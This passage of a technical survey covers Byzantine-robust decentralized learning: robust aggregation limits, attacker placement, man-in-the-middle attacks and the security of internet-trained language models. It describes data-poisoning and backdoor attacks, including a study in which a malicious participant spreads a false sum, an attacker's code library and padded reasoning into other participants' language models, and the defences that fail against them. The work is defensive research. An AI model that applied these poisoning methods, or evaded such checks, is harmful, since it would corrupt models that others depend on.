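| 1 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | No guarantee |
| 4 | 2.00 | No guarantee |

The proof extends the argument about Elm. It builds two situations in which everyone sends the same messages but different participants are honest, and shows that every model does badly in at least one of them. The proof doesn't depend on having a server, so a serverless protocol faces the same limit. In practice, robust rules can also fail when well under half of the participants are hostile. When Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest participants images of only one digit, all four robust rules they tried failed once more than a quarter of participants were hostile.

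In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) split the total error into an optimisation error, which shrinks as training continues, and a Byzantine error, which remains however much computing is used. They proved lower bounds on both and designed methods that come close to them, so a cleverer rule could do little better under the same assumptions.

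This error affects some honest participants more than others. In the example, a rule that ignores Elm's report and outputs 0.50 is 0.075 from the honest average when Elm is honest, but 0.30 from the value that fits Elm's patients. El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that Byzantine learning algorithms essentially filter out outliers and may therefore discard minorities. A protocol can meet its bound on the average loss and still give an unusual honest clinic a poor model.

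### Finding the attackers when data are alike

When honest participants' data come from the same source, an unusual participant is more likely to be an attacker, and the lasting error can disappear. *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses this to identify attackers and cut them off.

Each participant sets aside some of its data for a test. It trains for a while on the rest with an existing robust method, which brings the honest models close together. It then splits the reserved data in half, computes an update from each half and sends both to its neighbours. From these pairs, it calculates a suspicion score for each neighbour. It cuts off neighbours whose scores are above a threshold, which is chosen to limit the expected share of honest participants among them. Ordinary training continues on the remaining links.

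Zhang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, training then converges to a point where the slope is zero, about as fast as it would without attackers. Most of the earlier serverless methods in their comparison were proven only to get near such a point. The proof applies only when fewer than half the participants are hostile and the honest ones are connected without going through attackers.

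But the participants test their neighbours only once. In the proof, an attacker is a participant whose data come from a different source, so it looks unusual at the time of the test. An attacker that sent honest updates until the test was over, and bad ones afterwards, would keep its links. The method also doesn't suit clinics with different kinds of patients, because it would treat Elm as suspicious even if Elm were honest.

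### When participants can reach only their neighbours

The discussion so far has assumed that every clinic can send to every other. In a sparse network, where most participants have only a few neighbours, the share of hostile participants is a poor measure of the danger, because one attacker connected to everyone can do more harm than twenty attackers connected to only a few participants.

He and colleagues start from a minimum condition. If the attackers are removed, the honest participants must still form one connected network, because otherwise some of them can communicate only through attackers. Their method, clipped gossip, limits how far any one neighbour can move a participant's model. Participant i updates its model to

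Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τ)),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to neighbour j, and "clip" shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ. Suppose Ash has 0.56, τ is 0.10 and each neighbour has a weight of 0.2. Elm's 9.80 then moves Ash by 0.02 instead of 1.85, while Cedar's 0.62 has its full effect. An earlier version of the method had the name self-centred clipping, which is the filter for which Raynal and Troncoso found no threshold that allowed both fast learning and protection.

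The proof gives a lasting error of order δζ²/γ², where δ is the largest share of weight that any honest participant gives to attackers, ζ² plays the same role as G², and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how well connected the honest participants are. He and colleagues recommend adding random links to raise γ. In one of their test networks, a single extra link raised γ from 0.0154 to 0.0286, which by this formula cuts the error by a factor of about 3.4.

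That test network consisted of two tightly connected groups joined by one link, a shape that lets an attacker succeed with very few links. Suppose two regions each have 50 fully interconnected hospitals, and one link joins the regions. An attacker has one link into each region, so it controls two of about 2,450 links. All the hospitals in region A have the value 0. In the first case, region B also has 0, and the attacker pretends to be the gateway to another 50 hospitals that have 1. In the second, region B has 1, and the attacker pretends that its invented hospitals have 0. In both cases, the hospitals in region A see one link leading to zeros and one leading to ones, and cannot tell which is genuine. The true average is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so their estimate must be off by at least 0.25 in one of them. A list of members with their keys would expose the invented hospitals,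 but He and colleagues consider such a list unrealistic for general networks.

Robust rules can also do harm in such a network when there is no attacker. In an experiment by He and colleagues, one group had images of the digits 0 to 4 and the other had 5 to 9. The trimmed mean and the geometric median treated the only link to the other group as an outlier, and models in the first group never got more than half the digits right.

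*Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2024) shows how the attackers a network can tolerate depend on how well its honest participants are connected. Let b be the largest total weight of the links between attackers and any one honest participant. Let μ₂ be the algebraic connectivity of the honest network, which is zero if the network is in separate pieces and grows as the network becomes harder to split. If 2b ≥ μ₂, no algorithm can guarantee that an exchange brings honest participants closer on average to their true mean in every network with these values. A practical clipping rule, CS₊, gives this guarantee whenever 4b < μ₂. The table applies both conditions to ten honest participants, with a weight of 1 for every link.

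| Links among ten honest participants | μ₂ | Most attackers next to anyone, in theory | With CS₊ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked to everyone | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Two groups of five, each member linked to three in the other group | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ring | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Two groups of five joined by one link | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

When everyone is linked, the theoretical condition becomes the familiar limit of one third, and CS₊ tolerates up to one fifth. A zero in the table means that a designer who knows only μ₂ and b can't guarantee every honest participant a good model. Some method might still work on that particular network, because the impossibility result covers the worst network with the same μ₂ and b.

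In a small network, participants may also have to choose between nearly identical models and a better guarantee of accuracy. With ten honest participants and one attacker, all linked, one exchange with CS₊ reduces the average squared distance from the true mean to at most 40% of its original value. If participants keep exchanging until their values are the same, the attacker's small pushes add up, and the squared error of the final common value is only guaranteed to be at most 4.4 times the original average. With 40 honest participants and one attacker, that limit falls to about half the original average.

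### Giskard: a median by counting

*Giskard* gives all honest participants the same median without a server, and is designed for up to a million participants. It finds the median of each parameter through a series of yes/no questions. Suppose all values must lie between −1 and 1, the clinics have the same values as before, and Elm is hostile. The first question is "Is your value at most 0?" Nobody says yes, so the median is above 0. For 0.5, only Birch and Dale say yes. A majority needs three, so the median is above 0.5. For 0.75, all four honest clinics say yes, so the median is at most 0.75. Six questions narrow the median to between 0.531 and 0.5625.

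Elm can only answer yes or no, so it cannot send 9.80. Each lie changes a count by at most one, even if Elm's answers contradict each other. Everyone receives the same next question, so Elm also cannot lead the honest clinics to different results.

The participants form small committees arranged in a tree. Each participant splits its answer into secret shares for one committee. The committee checks that each answer is 0 or 1, replaces any other value with 0, and adds up the results. The committees pass their totals up the tree, still as secret shares. The top committee adds random noise to protect privacy, reveals the count, and sends the next question down the tree.

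The median itself would tolerate attackers up to one half. *Giskard* requires fewer than a quarter, because its method for computing on secret shares needs more than three quarters of each committee to be honest. Leaving out the privacy noise, the result is within

√((n − f)/(⌈n/2⌉ − f))

standard deviations of the honest average, plus half the width of the final interval. For 100 participants with 24 attackers, this is about 1.7 standard deviations. The limit grows with the spread of honest values, so differences between participants' data still matter. The privacy noise also shifts the counts, which lowers the number of attackers that the proof allows.

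The tests of the median, run without the cryptography and privacy noise, show the same dependence. With 25 of 100 participants hostile and a strong attack, a model for recognising handwritten digits reached 97% accuracy when participants had similar data, 93% when their data differed moderately, and only 18% when about half the participants had mostly one digit. For colour photographs, accuracy fell from 57% with similar data to 21% with moderately different data. A more elaborate rule, CAF, kept 97% accuracy when the digits were divided most unevenly, but computing it on secret shares would be too demanding.

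*Giskard* also requires a lot of communication. With 10% of participants hostile, the busiest participant would send and receive an estimated 392 GB in a network of a thousand, and about 2 TB in a network of a million. A design with a single committee can need hundreds of times more in the largest networks. These figures are for ten questions about a single parameter, and the traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so training a model with millions of parameters this way is far from practical.

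### What the thresholds assume about links

All these thresholds count hostile participants and assume that honest ones can reach each other.

| Method | Attackers tolerated | Links between honest participants | Identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDA | Fewer than 1/6 | Unaltered; may be slow but deliver eventually | Receivers know who sent each message |
| RB-TM | Fewer than 1/3 | Same as MDA | Same as MDA |
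| Clipped gossip | Depends on connectivity | Unaltered and on time | False identities left to other defences |
| CS₊ | Fewer than 1/5 if all are linked | On time; false values come only from attackers | Participants know a limit on b |
| *Giskard* | Fewer than 1/4 | Authenticated, private and on time | A trusted directory of keys |

*Giskard* also assumes that the attacker chooses which machines to take over before the protocol starts. The participants set up the committees once and reuse them in every round, so an attacker that could choose later might take over a whole committee.

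If an attacker controls an honest participant's links, that participant counts towards the number of hostile participants the protocol can tolerate. Ten clinics running RB-TM can tolerate three hostile ones. Suppose two are hostile and a man in the middle rewrites everything that Elm sends. To the others, Elm behaves like a third hostile clinic, and the guarantee still holds for the remaining seven. If the man in the middle does the same to Dale, the count reaches four and no clinic has a guarantee. Signatures prevent the rewriting, but a clinic whose messages never arrive also counts towards the three.

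Forging messages on a single link can remove the guarantee. Suppose ten honest participants use CS₊ and are all linked to each other and to one attacker. Then b is 1 and μ₂ is 10, so the condition 4b < μ₂ holds. If a man in the middle can forge messages on a link between two honest participants, each of them in effect has a second hostile neighbour, so b rises to 2. The honest network also loses that link, which lowers μ₂ to 8. Now 4b equals μ₂, so the guarantee no longer holds. If messages are signed, the man in the middle can only block the link. μ₂ still falls to 8, but b stays at 1, so the guarantee holds.

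If the attacker controls every link to Elm, no threshold helps Elm, even when all other participants are honest. A universal guarantee must therefore either exclude honest participants the attacker can cut off or assume there are none.

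## How unequally does an attack harm the honest participants in experiments?

An attacker that controls every link to Elm can ruin Elm's model while the other four clinics keep good ones. Experiments could show how often harm is concentrated like this, but most papers report only the average result of the honest participants.

*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024) is an exception because it reports the highest error rate and the highest attack success rate among honest participants. It introduces BALANCE, a rule by which each participant rejects models that are too far from its own. *FedSharp* (Sinha, Farajzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports both an overall figure and the worst honest participant's figure.

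In one simulation, a ring of 100 participants, 33 of them attackers in random positions, learned to read the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Each participant received models from the 66 participants before it, discarded those in which a single parameter stood out, and averaged the 33 remaining models that did best on its own data. The attackers sent the average of the honest models with a large change to one parameter. When participants had similar data, overall accuracy was 94.9% and the least accurate honest participant had 94.7%. When their data differed, the figures were 93.8% and 93.3%.

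The gap is probably so small because every participant receives models from two thirds of the network. Two neighbours on the ring choose from almost the same 66 models, so no position is much worse than another. The figures come from a single run, and Sinha and colleagues give no figure for the worst-off participant on photographs, where overall accuracy was only 33% to 49%.

### Where the attackers sit

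A participant's position in the network matters more when participants have few links. In *Data Poisoning Attacks in Gossip Learning*, Pham, Potop-Butucaru and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 or 150 participants, up to 30% of them attackers, in networks of five shapes. Each participant had 250 MNIST images. The attackers planted a backdoor by adding a nine-pixel mark to 20% of their images and labelling those images 0. Pham and colleagues measured how often honest participants' models classified marked images as 0 and how accurately they classified ordinary images, averaging both figures over the honest participants.

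With attackers in random places, four of the network shapes gave similar results. Honest participants usually read ordinary images about as well as without an attack, but misread 10% to 20% of marked images, 10 to 20 times the normal rate. The backdoor spread much further when participants sent whole models instead of small parts of them.

The fifth shape has a few hubs with many links, while most participants have very few. Moving the attackers from random places to the hubs raised the backdoor's average success by 48 percentage points. It also cut accuracy on ordinary images by 38 points, which the attackers didn't want, because it could give them away. In a "small-world" network, where participants have more equal numbers of links, the same move changed the two figures by only 1 and 6 points. (The results and the conclusion disagree about which figure changed by which amount.)

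Pham and colleagues also ran experiments in which each participant was online only 20% of the time. This slowed learning and made networks that exchange whole models more resistant to the attack, but otherwise made little difference. The attackers were offline just as often, so the test doesn't cover an attacker that stays online while its victims come and go. In the network with hubs, 40 randomly placed attackers did only slightly more harm than 20 at the hubs.

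Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, worked out which places an attacker should choose. Their score for a set of attackers B is

Φ = (1/|H|) · Σ (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ, summed over honest participants i, attackers k and exchanges t = 1 to T.

H is the set of honest participants, and W is the table of weights that participants give each other's models. The entry (Wᵗ)ᵢₖ is the weight with which something sent by k reaches i after exactly t exchanges. The score is therefore the average exposure of honest participants to the attackers. A program picks attackers one at a time to raise the score, then swaps them for other participants as long as doing so raises it further.

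The experiments tested this on MNIST with 50 participants, five of them attackers, for 30 rounds of plain averaging. Each participant had four or five links on average. In one attack, the attackers added the same large error to every model they sent. In the other, they planted a backdoor with a small white square. The table gives averages over honest participants and five repetitions.

| Network | Accuracy lost (points), random places | Accuracy lost (points), chosen places | Backdoor success, random places | Backdoor success, chosen places |
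|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten tight groups in a ring | 18.2 | 21.2 | 39% | 44% |
| Ten tight groups, each with links to four others | 19.8 | 20.8 | 41% | 45% |
| A few hubs with many links | 14.1 | 20.5 | 20% | 60% |
| Five loose communities | 16.1 | 21.3 | 27% | 65% |
| A dense core and a sparse edge | 13.1 | 20.8 | 17% | 61% |
| Links only between nearby participants | 15.2 | 20.6 | 32% | 49% |

Placing attackers at random understates the danger most in networks with hubs or a core. Taking over the participants with the most links works well in those networks, but in the last network it did no better than choosing participants at random.

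### What an average can hide

Gabrielli and Tolomei also tested BALANCE in a ring and a random network, each with 20 participants, four of them attackers. With the attackers in the places used by the original BALANCE evaluation, the backdoor worked on average 16.0% of the time in the ring and 39.2% in the random network. When they moved the four attackers to chosen places, the figures rose to 82.4% and 99.8%.

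Individual results appear as colours on maps of the networks, and the averages are given as numbers. From an average over 16 honest participants, we can work out how unequal the harm could be. In the ring, the average is 16.0%, so the backdoor could work every time on two participants and 4% of the time on each of the other 14.

| Network and attackers' places | Average backdoor success | Most participants that could be at 100% | Most participants that could be at 0% |
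|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, original places | 16.0% | 2 | 13 |
| Random network, original places | 39.2% | 6 | 9 |
| Ring, chosen places | 82.4% | 13 | 2 |
| Random network, chosen places | 99.8% | 15 | 0 |

We can tell what happened to every honest participant only from the last average, which means that none of them can be below about 96%. The first average could come from 16 slightly affected participants or from two ruined ones. In a ring, we would sooner expect two ruined participants, since Gabrielli and Tolomei found that under plain averaging a backdoor survives for only a few steps from the attacker.

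The original evaluation of BALANCE reported the result for the worst-off honest participant, but it didn't place the attackers where they would do most harm. The later evaluation did, but it reported the damage as an average, so neither reports how much the worst-off participant is harmed when attackers are placed that way.

### Surrounding one victim

Both placement studies assume that the attacker wants to harm the network as a whole. An attacker that wants to harm only Ash would choose different places, and we can see from Gabrielli and Tolomei's score why an average would not reveal such an attack.

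Suppose ten clinics form a ring, and each gives a weight of one third to its own model and to each neighbour's. An attacker controls either two clinics on opposite sides of the ring or Ash's two neighbours. The table gives the exposure of the eight honest clinics after two exchanges, calculated from the formula without the averaging.

| Attackers' places | Least exposed | Average | Most exposed |
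|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the ring | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Either side of Ash | 0 | 0.31 | 1.11 |

Surrounding Ash doubles the exposure of the worst-off clinic but lowers both the average exposure and that of the best-off clinic. The average falls because some of each attacker's influence flows through Ash to the other attacker, where it harms nobody. A program that maximises average exposure would therefore reject this placement, and a test that reports only averages would rate it as the milder attack.

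A real victim's exposure also depends on how many neighbours it has. In the network with hubs that Pham and colleagues simulated, many participants have only one or two neighbours, so an attacker can surround one of them by taking over one or two machines.

### Attacks on the links themselves

All the attackers so far are participants that send bad models, so these experiments cover an impersonator that has taken over a machine but not one that forges an identity. Sinha and colleagues rule out forged identities by assuming that receivers know who sent each model. Few experiments include a man in the middle. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* cites two studies that introduced such attacks to federated learning, besides the one that slowed the network down. *SecureDrive-FL* (2026), a study of driver monitoring, includes an attacker that intercepts updates on their way to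 a server and tries to replace them. Because the server sends every participant the same model, this kind of attack cannot single out a victim.

*RESIST* (Fang, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) tested a strong man-in-the-middle attack on serverless learning. In most of the tests, 50 honest participants were each linked to about half of the others, for roughly 600 links in total. On some links, the attacker replaced the model in transit with random numbers. With ordinary averaging, accuracy on MNIST was 88.16% without an attack and collapsed when the attacker controlled a single link.

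Their defence, RESIST, uses a trimmed mean that drops the b highest and b lowest values, where b is the number of bad links the designer expects. Participants exchange and trim several times between training steps, which brings their models closer together. With four bad links, average accuracy was about 0.7 points lower than without an attack on MNIST and about 0.6 points lower on photographs. When each participant had images of only one digit, four bad links lowered accuracy by about 3 points. Fang and colleagues compare this with a loss of about 8 points in an earlier study of hostile participants with similarly divided data. An attacker who controls a participant's machine can corrupt the network's only examples of a digit, whereas an attacker on a link can change messages but not a participant's data.

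These figures are averages over all 50 participants, and the attacker picked its links at random. An average loss of 0.7 points is 35 points in total, which could in principle fall on one participant. The repeated exchanges make that unlikely when the bad links are scattered.

A targeted attack could produce it, however. Suppose b is 4 and the attacker takes five of the 25 or so links into Elm, which is fewer than 1% of the links in the network. Elm drops the four lowest values, but a fifth extreme value remains and ruins its average. Elm's neighbours each receive only one bad model, Elm's own, and trim it away. If Elm's accuracy falls from 88% to 10%, the rate for random guessing, the average over 50 participants drops by 1.6 points.

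Noisy links can also do damage without an attacker. Sinha and colleagues added a little random noise to every model in transit, as a poor radio connection might. Basil, in which each participant continues from the single best model it receives, ended at 29.4% accuracy on MNIST when attackers sent random models. It rejected all of those models, and its accuracy decayed similarly without attackers, so the noise caused most of the loss.

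### Learning whom to trust

If harm comes through particular neighbours, a participant could try to learn which ones to avoid. *Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (Vaishnav, Rangwala and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 100 simulated devices that move around and can reach only nearby devices. They learn to recognise activities such as walking and sitting from motion sensors, and each has a different mix of data. Between 10% and 80% of the devices are attackers, which send random models and lie about their links.

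Each device publishes a signed list of the devices it can reach. If Elm has just received a message from Birch, Birch's list should include Elm. The attackers list only one another, so they contradict themselves in every round and soon lose trust. With 30% attackers, honest devices ended with an average trust score of about 0.99 and attackers with 0.01. Each device also tests incoming models on its own data and rejects those with abnormally large parameters. In all runs, the attackers' models ended with no weight.

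Vaishnav and colleagues report the average accuracy of honest devices. On the UCI HAR dataset, the trust method reached 96.0% with 10% attackers and 93.6% with 30%, compared with about 92% for devices that learned alone. Plain averaging never exceeded 22%. With 40% to 60% attackers, the trust method reached only 88.0% to 90.7%, while learning alone still gave about 92%. With 80% attackers, the figures were 90.8% and 92.7%. These UCI HAR results contradict the abstract, which says that the method beats learning alone at every share of attackers on both datasets. Vaishnav and colleagues report that it did so on the other dataset, PAMAP2.

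If the average is lower than it would be if every device learned alone, at least one device must have lost by collaborating, even though no attacker's model got through. But a higher average doesn't show that every device gained. When the average gain is four points with 10% attackers, some devices could still have lost ten. The margins of error don't rule this out, because they describe the variation between three runs, not between devices.

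The test also favours the defence. An attacker that took over Birch and reported its links truthfully would pass the check on lists. Only the tests of its models could then expose it, and they would detect a subtle backdoor less easily than random numbers.

### When the average is enough

Some defences preserve average accuracy without stopping the attack. In *Byzantine Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Learning Systems that Exchange Chunked Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, Donev (2025) had each participant send a different third of its model to each of three neighbours. About 19% of participants were attackers. A defence called Sentinel preserved average accuracy on photographs but did not stop the attacks. Limiting the size of updates weakened the attacks but lowered average accuracy, so Sentinel would look better on that measure alone. In Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests, BALANCE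 sometimes let a backdoor spread further than plain averaging did.

A defence may also do well against most attacks and fail badly against one. *SwarmShield* (Justine, Manamohan and colleagues, 2026) tested a trust-based defence with three participants, one of them malicious, who all used the same model. On heart recordings with two possible diagnoses, the defence raised accuracy from 86.8% to 98.2% under one attack. Under another, in which the malicious participant swapped labels, accuracy was 40.8% without the defence and 2.0% with it. On photographs, the defence raised accuracy to about 71% under all four attacks. But the undefended model scored about 58% with or without an attack, so the defence can't have gained accuracy by undoing the attacks' damage.

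Some applications need only good average performance. If 50 roadside sensors each predict traffic and a control centre takes the median of their predictions, two ruined sensors hardly matter. The provider of a phone keyboard may care mainly about the total number of wrong suggestions, which the average measures directly if everyone types about the same amount. In both cases, good results in one place can make up for bad results in another. At the clinics, a patient at Elm gets a reading only from Elm's model, so good results elsewhere don't help that patient.

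The worst score can also misrepresent harm, because the participant with that score may not have lost the most. Suppose an attack lowers Elm's score from 60% to 58% and Ash's from 92% to 70%. Elm has the worst score, but Ash lost much more. Gabrielli and Tolomei avoid this problem by comparing each participant with its own result in a run without attackers, but they then average the differences. The largest difference would show the greatest individual loss.

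Which defence a designer picks can depend on the measure used. Suppose stricter trimming lowers accuracy by one point for each of 100 participants but keeps one of them from falling from 88% to 10%. The stricter rule then lowers the average by about 0.2 points, so a designer who goes by the average would reject it, while one who needs every participant above 80% would have to accept it.

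## What do systems that train models over the internet promise today?

The clinics collaborate because they can't share their data. Projects that train language models over the internet usually use public data, and their contributors supply computing power instead. Most of these projects maintain one shared model, so the existential and universal guarantees coincide.

Three such projects have published their security designs. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 32 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained to solve mathematics and programming problems. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a model more than twice as large, whose contributors coordinated through Bittensor, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that pays them in tokens. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Pluralis-8B,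 which the company Pluralis Research trained in May and June 2026 with the help of 330 outside machines.

All three teams call their projects "permissionless", but they control entry to different degrees.

| | Covenant-72B | INTELLECT-2 | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Anyone with about eight top-end graphics processors | Anyone with a compatible machine | Anyone with a good enough machine and connection, up to 60 machines at once |
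| Identity | Blockchain registration | A key on a ledger and a signed invitation | A key and a credential signed by Pluralis |
| Main check | Effect of each update on the model's errors | Proof that the right model produced the text | Unmodified software at entry |
| After a failed check | Lower pay and exclusion from the average | A penalty and eviction | Refused entry, or no new credential |

*Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says that Nous Research would screen providers of computing power while testing its Psyche network and open the network over time.

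### Paying for updates that help

Covenant-72B uses a scoring system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. A validator takes a contributor's update Δ and calculates

score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ),

where θ is the shared model, β is a small step size and L is the loss on a random sample of text. A helpful update lowers the loss and gets a positive score. Single scores are noisy, so the validator ranks contributors by their results over many rounds. To catch contributors who copy others' updates, it also assigns each one its own portion of text and checks that the update helps more on that portion than elsewhere.

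Raynal and Troncoso argued that a participant that can judge updates well has little to learn from others. That isn't an obstacle here, because the validator has representative data and lacks only the computing power to train on all of it.

The validator also lacks the computing power to test every update. In a 2025 training run of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the system averaged updates from the 15 top-ranked contributors in each round, but validators could compare only five contributors per round, so at least ten of the 15 updates went into the model without this test. The system scaled all updates to the same size to keep any one update from dominating. Covenant-72B scales them relative to their median size. Lidin and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that some attackers may still escape detection, and that others may do damage with a single bad update before their rank falls.

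Gauntlet discourages Sybil identities by making pay proportional to the square of a contributor's score. If scores grew in proportion to computing power, someone who split ten processors among ten identities would earn about a tenth as much as with a single identity. But this deters only people who want tokens. In the 2025 run, the top 15 contributors had equal shares in the average, so an attacker who wanted to influence the model would gain from having several identities among them.

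The finished Covenant-72B answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text in a conventional data centre, scored 65.6%. The result shows that nobody ruined this run, but it doesn't prove that an attacker would have failed.

### Splitting the model into stages

Pluralis-8B was too large for most contributors' machines, so Pluralis divided it into seven stages. Each contributor held a copy of one stage, and text passed through all seven in order. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself. Its machines also did all the averaging that kept copies of the same stage similar.

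A central service called the Authorizer tested each new machine's hardware and connection and checked that it ran an unmodified version of the official program. It then signed a credential for the machine's key. Machines used these credentials to identify one another without contacting the Authorizer each time. The credentials expired quickly, so Pluralis could expel a machine by not renewing its credential.

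The credentials stop forged identities but not the takeover of a member's machine. The averaging adds little protection, because the method Avraham and colleagues describe is an ordinary weighted average, which one very bad copy can spoil.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, 2026) defends the signals that pass between stages by placing trusted verifiers there. Each verifier keeps a running average of past signals and flags a worker whose signal differs from it by more than a threshold τ. A deviation of more than 100τ brings an immediate ban. Smaller violations bring a ban after the fifth, although a worker can clear a violation by behaving well for 100 steps.

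They prove that training converges to a neighbourhood of a point where the slope of the loss is zero, and that the neighbourhood's size is proportional to τ. The guarantee holds only if fewer than half the workers in every stage are malicious, the verifiers are trustworthy, and the first and last stages are honest. It doesn't cover attacks on the averaging between copies of a stage.

A second result shows how many attackers the whole network can contain if workers join stages at random. With p stages of d workers each, every stage has an honest majority with probability at least 1 − ε if the number of attackers is at most

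dp/2 − p·√((d/2)·ln(p/ε)).

For five stages of 16 workers and ε = 5%, the formula allows nine attackers among the 80 workers. For 16 stages of eight workers, the arrangement in most of the tests, it gives a negative number, so there is no guarantee. The tests fixed the share of attackers in each stage, which avoided this problem. Pluralis-8B also didn't place workers at random, since the Authorizer sent newcomers to whichever stage needed them most.

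In tests with a quarter of the workers malicious, SENTINEL stopped most of the attacks that would have ruined the model. Without an attack, the model's loss was 3.82. Several attacks raised it above 7 without a defence, but left it at about 3.8 with SENTINEL. Some attacks that reversed the signs of training signals escaped detection completely, but they raised the loss to about 3.99 at most.

The defence can also harm honest participants. In one test with a larger model, it caught every worker that was sending outdated signals, but 62.5% of the workers it identified as malicious were honest.

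### Checking text instead of updates

INTELLECT-2's contributors use the current model to generate answers to problems, and they send those answers instead of updates. Prime Intellect's own computers then train the next version on the answers. This is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

With each answer, a contributor sends a TOPLOC proof, a compact record of the model's internal calculations. A trusted validator runs the finished text through the model and compares the results with the proof. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text. The validator also checks that the model could plausibly have chosen those words, and that the contributor hasn't stopped early to save computing time or picked easy problems.

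These checks create a new risk from a man in the middle. If someone alters the model on its way to an honest contributor, that contributor's proofs will fail and Prime Intellect may evict the contributor. To prevent this, contributors compute a checksum (a short fingerprint) of the model they receive and compare it with the checksum sent by the training computers. But that checksum passes through the same relay servers as the model, so this protection depends on the relays being trustworthy.

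A TOPLOC proof shows that the right model processed an answer. It doesn't show that the answer is safe to learn from.

### What one member can teach the others

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) studied that danger in networks where participants exchange answers and each trains its own model on them. Two of the three work at Gensyn, a company that runs such a network. The attacker in their study is an ordinary member with a valid identity.

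The training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question. An answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. If six of twelve answers are right and score 1, and the others score 0, each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training makes every word in a right answer more likely, including words unrelated to why it was right, so the model can still learn something harmful from an answer with a perfect score.

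Robust aggregation doesn't help here because it looks for outliers among numerical updates, while these participants exchange text, according to *Hail to the Thief*, Gensyn's blog post about the study. Looking for unusual scores doesn't work either, because correct answers can be rare early in training and the models need to learn from them.

In most of the experiments, one of four participants was malicious, and each participant had a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first rejects an answer if any word is not among the 50 that the receiver's own model ranks as most likely at that point. It works only if all participants have the same model. The second uses a separate language model to check whether each answer is correct and free of malicious content.

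| Behaviour the attacker tried to spread | Effect on honest participants' answers | With the likelihood check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant phrase | In nearly 100% | Prevented | Prevented |
| The claim that 2 + 2 = 5 | In about 90% of cases | Not prevented | Spread at first, then faded after 50 rounds |
| Use of an attacker's library in code | In over 50% | Prevented | Prevented |
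| Needlessly long reasoning | More than twice as long | Not prevented | Not prevented |

The irrelevant phrase reached nearly 100% within about 40 training rounds. These figures are averages over the three honest participants. If the average is about 90%, none of them can be much below 70%, so even a guarantee that at least one honest participant gets a model free of the false sum would have failed. An average of 50% leaves open the possibility that one participant was entirely unaffected.

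The judge also rejected about a quarter of the correct, honest solutions in a separate test. A larger judge accepted 96% of them, but let through 37% of the answers with the irrelevant phrase. The paper reports that the judge fully prevented the attack on code, but Gensyn's post about the same study says the team didn't succeed in using the judge for code. Neither defence faced an attacker who knew about it and tried to get around it.

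If all participants have the same model and reveal the random numbers they use, others can repeat the generation exactly and reject anything that differs. Blagoev and colleagues suggest this but didn't build it. Recomputation generally takes a lot of computing power, and different hardware can give slightly different results. Gensyn's *Verde* describes a system in which referees reduce the computation by finding the first step where two results differ and repeating only that step.

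INTELLECT-2 has a feature that might limit the attack on length, although Prime Intellect added it to let users control how long the model reasons. Each answer has a target length and loses 0.0003 points for every token (a word or part of a word) above or below it. A correct answer earns one point, but loses 0.6 points if it is 2,000 tokens too long.

### Going back to an earlier version

If an attack on gossip learning ruins Elm's model, Elm may be able to get a good one from Ash. In a project with one shared model, no participant has a better copy, so the project can only return to an earlier version that it saved, called a checkpoint. It can recover if at least one checkpoint is good, so checkpoints take the place of an existential guarantee.

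How far back the list must go depends on how quickly someone notices the damage. Suppose a project saves a version every c steps and keeps the last m. If the damage began D steps ago, a version from before it is certain to exist when

(m − 1)·c ≥ D.

INTELLECT-2's relay servers keep the last five versions of the model to supply contributors. These would be enough to undo damage only if someone noticed it within four steps, so a project that wants to undo older damage needs a longer archive.

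Pluralis-8B saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, or about every seven hours at its usual speed, and Pluralis's software includes rollback tools. The project loses at most about seven hours of work if someone notices an attack immediately, but if nobody notices for a week, it loses everything since the last clean checkpoint, however often it saved.

Someone also has to choose the right version of the model. A test on trusted examples can identify a version from before a sudden collapse, but it may not reveal a backdoor. If the attacker took part from the start, the untrained model may be the only clean version. Lidin and colleagues published intermediate checkpoints of Covenant-72B, so outsiders can test them too.

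Whoever supplies the checkpoints has great power over an otherwise open project. In the 2025 version of Gauntlet, newcomers got their checkpoints from the validator with the largest stake, meaning the tokens it had deposited and could lose for misbehaving. If that validator supplied a bad checkpoint, every newcomer would start from it. For Pluralis-8B, contributors downloaded checkpoints that Pluralis's own machines had saved.

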